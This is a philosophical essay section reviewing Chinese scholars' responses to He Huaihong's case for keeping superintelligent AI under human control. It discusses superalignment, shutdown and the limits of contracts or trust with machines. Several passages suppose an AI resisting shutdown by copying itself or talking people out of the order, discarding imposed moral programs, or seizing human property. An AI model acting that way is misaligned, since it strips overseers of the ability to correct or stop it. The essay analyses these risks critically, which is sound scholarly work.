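A brief search found no published work that quotes or answers He Huaihong's essay. Replies may well exist in Chinese journals, but several writers who seemed likely to discuss him don't mention him. Yuan Wei, a Marxist scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, cites an article from Exploration and Free Views, the journal that published the essay, but chooses Zhao Tingyang as the Chinese philosopher to argue against. Han Shuifa, a professor in He Huaihong's department, criticized plans to halt or control superior machines in 2019 but didn't name him. These writers seem to have reached their views separately from his. He Huaihong's answers to them in this section are therefore likely ones, inferred from his ethics, except where his 2012 essay addresses the point directly.

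He Huaihong continued to write about AI after 2018. In March 2020, Citic Press published *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a book from the Berggruen workshops with chapters by 17 thinkers. According to the Berggruen Institute, his chapter is called "Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age" (回到轴心时代思考人工智能). The Axial Age is the philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries around 500 BCE, when Confucius, the Buddha and the early Greek philosophers taught. A return to that period would suit someone who bases his ethics on the golden rule, but the title is no evidence that he had stopped ranking control first, and it is unclear whether his view changed after 2018. Judging by the titles alone, Zhao's chapter, "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble", is closer to the argument of the 2018 essay.

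### Can machines surpass people?

Song Bing, who directs the institute's China centre and edited the book, reports in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. If they are right, the problem He Huaihong describes will never arise.

Song doesn't set out their reasons, but Yuan (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, gives a detailed argument from Marxist theory. On this view, practice (实践), the purposeful and conscious remaking of the world, sets people apart. Marx wrote that even the worst architect is ahead of the best bee, because the architect has already built the structure in his head. Yuan argues that a machine has no such plan. It carries out instructions, can't go beyond the range its designers fixed, and doesn't know what it is doing.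 AlphaGo, for example, beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. A machine doesn't even have an animal's need for food. Yuan concludes that AI is "machine 2.0", an upgraded machine that can't surpass people in every respect or rule them.

Yuan's conclusion doesn't follow. Yuan thinks that anyone who fears machine rule must be assuming that the machine is a person, but He Huaihong's argument doesn't need that assumption. Bostrom's paperclip machine does its damage without any of the qualities Yuan lists. Yuan's claim that AI can't create anything new also looks wrong now, because by 2026 AI systems were producing original mathematical proofs.

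Wang and Ma (2023), philosophers at Xiamen University, argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that none of the standard objections rules out a machine mind in principle. One of these is John Searle's Chinese room, on which Yuan relies. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions correctly by following an English rulebook, and infers that running a program isn't the same as understanding. Wang and Ma reply, crediting an anonymous reviewer, that a future robot could connect the words it hears with the objects around it and with its own plans, and that such a robot should count as understanding. Their general argument is functionalist. They hold that a mind doesn't need a brain, because a mental state is whatever plays the right part between input and behaviour, just as a mousetrap is whatever catches mice, regardless of what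 it is made of.

Wang and Ma then make the odd claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle but superintelligence isn't. They imagine that a virus is about to kill everyone, dogs are immune, and surgeons save people by moving their brains into dogs' bodies. The usual ways of telling people from dogs would then fail. They infer that no necessary difference separates people from other things, so nobody could say whether a machine had matched human intelligence, and the goal of matching it makes no sense. They argue that superintelligence avoids this problem because people can recognize a clear case without an exact boundary, just as they can recognize a bald man without counting his hairs.

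But the baldness example counts against the first half of the claim. Men do go bald, although nobody can identify the hair whose loss made them bald, and a machine could likewise pass through the human level without anyone being able to say when. He Huaihong does not need to settle this dispute, since his thesis concerns only superintelligence, which Wang and Ma expect to arrive.

### Does a superior machine have to be a rival?

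Wang and Ma agree with He Huaihong that a superior machine could threaten human survival. They think people would have no advantage in a contest with it, so they want to avoid one. In their account, societies so far have had only one kind of advanced intelligence, and each new kind destroys and replaces the last. They want a society in which several kinds live together for mutual benefit, and they list nine candidates, ranging from genetically enhanced people to swarms of robots and minds that exist only in virtual worlds. To get there, they argue, people should give up the principle that AI may only obey, accept that machines could be moral agents, and cultivate compassion in them early. They also ask for legal limits and for independent review committees like those in medicine.

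The argument is realistic about human weakness, and a side that is sure to lose a fight has good reason to look for an alternative. But mutual benefit doesn't by itself protect the weaker side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people working alone produce 2 and the machine working alone produces 9, while together they produce 12. Both can gain by cooperating. But if the machine could seize what people own and produce 11 without them, it would cooperate only for at least 11 of the 12. People would then get at most 1, half of what they produced on their own. If the machine could produce 12 after seizing their property, it would have no material reason to leave them anything.

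The outcome therefore depends on whether people can prevent the seizure, which is the same control problem. He Huaihong would probably say that people should give up the principle of obedience last, once they know how the machine behaves, rather than as a first step towards harmony.

Li Chenyang, another contributor to the 2020 book, accepts much of what other people fear. Di Toro explains that Li thinks AI will end humanity in the sense that people will irreversibly lose the special status they have claimed, though they won't necessarily die out. Li draws on Daoism, which puts less weight on the difference between people and other things, and thinks people may merge with advanced AI instead of staying distinct from it. This could extend human life in new ways. The machines would also have to be ethical, and Li takes two models for this from the ancient Confucians Mencius, who traced morality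 to a kind heart, and Xunzi, who thought people became moral only through strict rules.

Xunzi's model is closer to He Huaihong's, because a rule against force applies regardless of what goes on inside the machine. Di Toro doubts the Mencian model. In Chinese thought, the heart (心) feels as well as thinks, and it belongs to a body, so it is unclear how something without feeling could have empathy.

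Li's argument still creates a problem for He Huaihong's idea of stewardship, since a machine that reasoned better than people would have a stronger claim to be the steward. He Huaihong could require consciousness as well as reason, but then the case for human control would fail if a machine became conscious, which Wang and Ma think possible. He Huaihong would do better to appeal to survival, since people are justified in keeping control of a machine that could kill them, whether or not it reasons better than they do.

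### The machine or its owner

Another of Yuan's arguments doesn't depend on what machines can do. Suppose a new system halves the labour needed in a factory with 100 workers. A private owner can dismiss 50 of them. If the workers own the factory, the same system lets all 100 keep their jobs and go home at midday. More generally, Yuan holds that the benefits and risks of AI come from how it is used, and that the mode of production, including who owns the machines, ultimately decides how it is used.

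He expects AI under capitalism to bring mass unemployment, a rich minority who upgrade their own bodies and genes, a trade in private data, and wars with intelligent weapons. He thinks such wars are the real reason Hawking feared that AI could end humanity. Under socialism, he thinks, the same technology would give everyone more free time, and the remaining risks would be small enough to control. He concludes that China has an unmatched institutional advantage and should seize the opportunity to develop AI.

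Yuan's argument is persuasive about unemployment, and profit is one reason why firms don't want to slow down. The argument is much less persuasive about control, because ownership determines whom a machine serves only while people can control it. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 belonged to a socialist state, and a public laboratory could lose control of a program just as a private one could. Yuan warns about the dangers of AI under capitalism but urges a socialist country to press ahead with it, and He Huaihong would probably object to that advice too.

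### Holding machines back or improving people

Han (2019), in *Humanism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to answering the case for restraint directly. Han considers proposals to stop developing superior machines, to find a way to control them before they arrive, or to write human morality into their programs, and regards most of these ideas as imagination with no basis in reality. Han argues that a machine able to copy itself could surely also upgrade the programs people had forced on it, and might discard the moral ones.

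Han thinks the pessimists expect people to lose to machines because they unfairly compare machines that keep improving with people who stay as they are, when people have always changed. If the first modern humans had debated whether to cook their food, a cautious party might have warned that cooking would enlarge the brain, lengthen life and increase inequality by producing a few exceptionally clever individuals. If that party had won, nobody would be here to discuss AI. Han therefore wants people to direct their own evolution through gene editing, implants and perhaps direct links between brain and computer. Superior machines might even help by giving people a competitor.

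The story about cooking is a good answer to anyone who objects to change as such, but He Huaihong objects to a particular change that people might be unable to correct afterwards. Han's point about rewriting also applies only to a machine that already exists, so it doesn't rule out the simplest form of restraint, which is not to build the machine.

Human improvement may also be too slow. A child born with edited genes would need about twenty years to become an engineer, and in that time a developer releasing one new model a year would release twenty. Implants would be quicker, but Han admits that one could contain a back door or a harmful program. People who used implants to keep up with the machines they were supposed to control would then depend on a device in their own brains that might not be safe.

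Han's best reply is that people have so far decided the direction of AI, and that each advance in AI has also shown an advance in human ability. If people stopped improving, AI would stop too. This argument was reasonable in 2019, but it becomes less so as AI does more of the research that improves AI. He Huaihong also has a moral reason for doubt. In a 2012 essay, he asked people to limit their desires, and he would probably include the desire for an upgraded body.

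### Is China less alarmed?

Song offers a general explanation of why China has panicked less than the West about existential risk from AI. Song argues that none of the three main Chinese traditions, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, gives human beings the supreme place in the universe. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so a digital being could be just one more kind of super-being. Song adds that the *I Ching*, or Book of Changes, teaches people to regard change and uncertainty as normal. Di Toro repeated the claim about the three traditions in 2026, but citing Song, so it doesn't count as separate evidence.

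He Huaihong and Zhao both rank the danger from superintelligence above all nearer dangers, but two counterexamples can't refute a claim about a tendency. They also may not be good test cases, because both are still fairly human-centred. He Huaihong makes people the stewards of all things, and Zhao fears that humanity will lose its place in the world. Song could say that this is why they worry.

Wang and Ma are a better test. They tell people to abandon the human-centred position outright, yet warn that this may be the last good moment to act if humanity is to survive. Similarly, Zeng wrote about harmony between people and AI for the 2020 book, and by 2026 he was asking developers to put safety before speed. Non-anthropocentrism evidently doesn't prevent alarm, though it might still reduce it on average.

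Song's own article suggests a simpler explanation. If many philosophers doubt that machines will surpass people, that doubt alone would keep them calm, whatever they think about humanity's place in the universe. She acknowledges that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in industrializing China, which makes it harder to explain present attitudes by ancient texts. Showing that Chinese philosophers worry less than Western ones would require a survey of both, and Song cites none.

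She and He Huaihong agree more on remedies than her talk of calm suggests. She reports that many Chinese philosophers want respect for natural ways of life to guide AI and sometimes to suppress it. Many also think people should start by examining themselves, because only ethically responsible people will create morally sound AI. He Huaihong's reading of ritual as self-restraint belongs to the same tradition.

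### Superintelligence at Fudan, 2025 and 2026

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, has produced the most sustained recent work. Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025) reports that the university held a forum in April 2025 on "ultraintelligent" machines, Good's word from 1965, and that Yang spoke there about bringing different perspectives together.

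Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reviews several proposed remedies. Yang thinks superalignment, the attempt to align machines more intelligent than their supervisors, has a sound logical basis but requires the weak to defeat the strong. Another proposal would delay superintelligence by feeding models synthetic data until they deteriorate. A third, the "Gödel bomb", is apparently Zhao's self-destruct device, and its proposer has since abandoned it. Yang instead proposes that the machine adopt human beings as its highest end. Such a machine would shut itself down when people ordered it to, without talking them out of the order or copying itself to survive.

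The principle might not make a machine behave like this, though people would certainly want it to. A machine that ran a city's hospitals could treat its patients' lives as a reason to stay on. Under a plain rule against resisting shutdown, of the kind He Huaihong's ethics favours, it would at least have no ends to weigh against shutting down.

In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025) ("Reflections on AI Continuity and an Ontological Inquiry"), Yang argues against the idea that superintelligence will just be a better tool. Tools improve by degrees, but Yang sees a break when a tool becomes an agent, and another when that agent learns from experiences no human body could have. People can throw away a broken tool without owing it an explanation, but a superintelligence told to switch off might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to change their minds.

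So far this supports He Huaihong, but Yang's response is nearly the opposite of restraint. Yang proposes a contract between people and superintelligence, arguing that they aren't essentially bound to harm each other and that both develop better together. Yang suggests that people may even have to trust superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God.

Abraham is a poor example because his trust led him to raise a knife over his son. He Huaihong could hardly accept people obeying such an order from a machine, however much it knew. The contract has a more ordinary weakness. People would need some way to hold the stronger party to it, and trusting that party unconditionally means giving up on finding one.

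Yang (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* that superintelligence might resolve questions about existence that lie beyond experience. Yang accepts that media stories about superintelligence can do harm, but argues that critics who dismiss it as new industry jargon or a form of entertainment overlook its philosophical importance. He Huaihong could count resolving such questions among the benefits that depend on control.

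In July 2026 Yang and colleagues at Fudan published a think-tank report, 超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对 ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), for a forum at the World AI Conference. Its eleven advisers include Duan Weiwen, who had separated the designer's responsibility from the operator's in 2017, but not He Huaihong or Zhao Tingyang.
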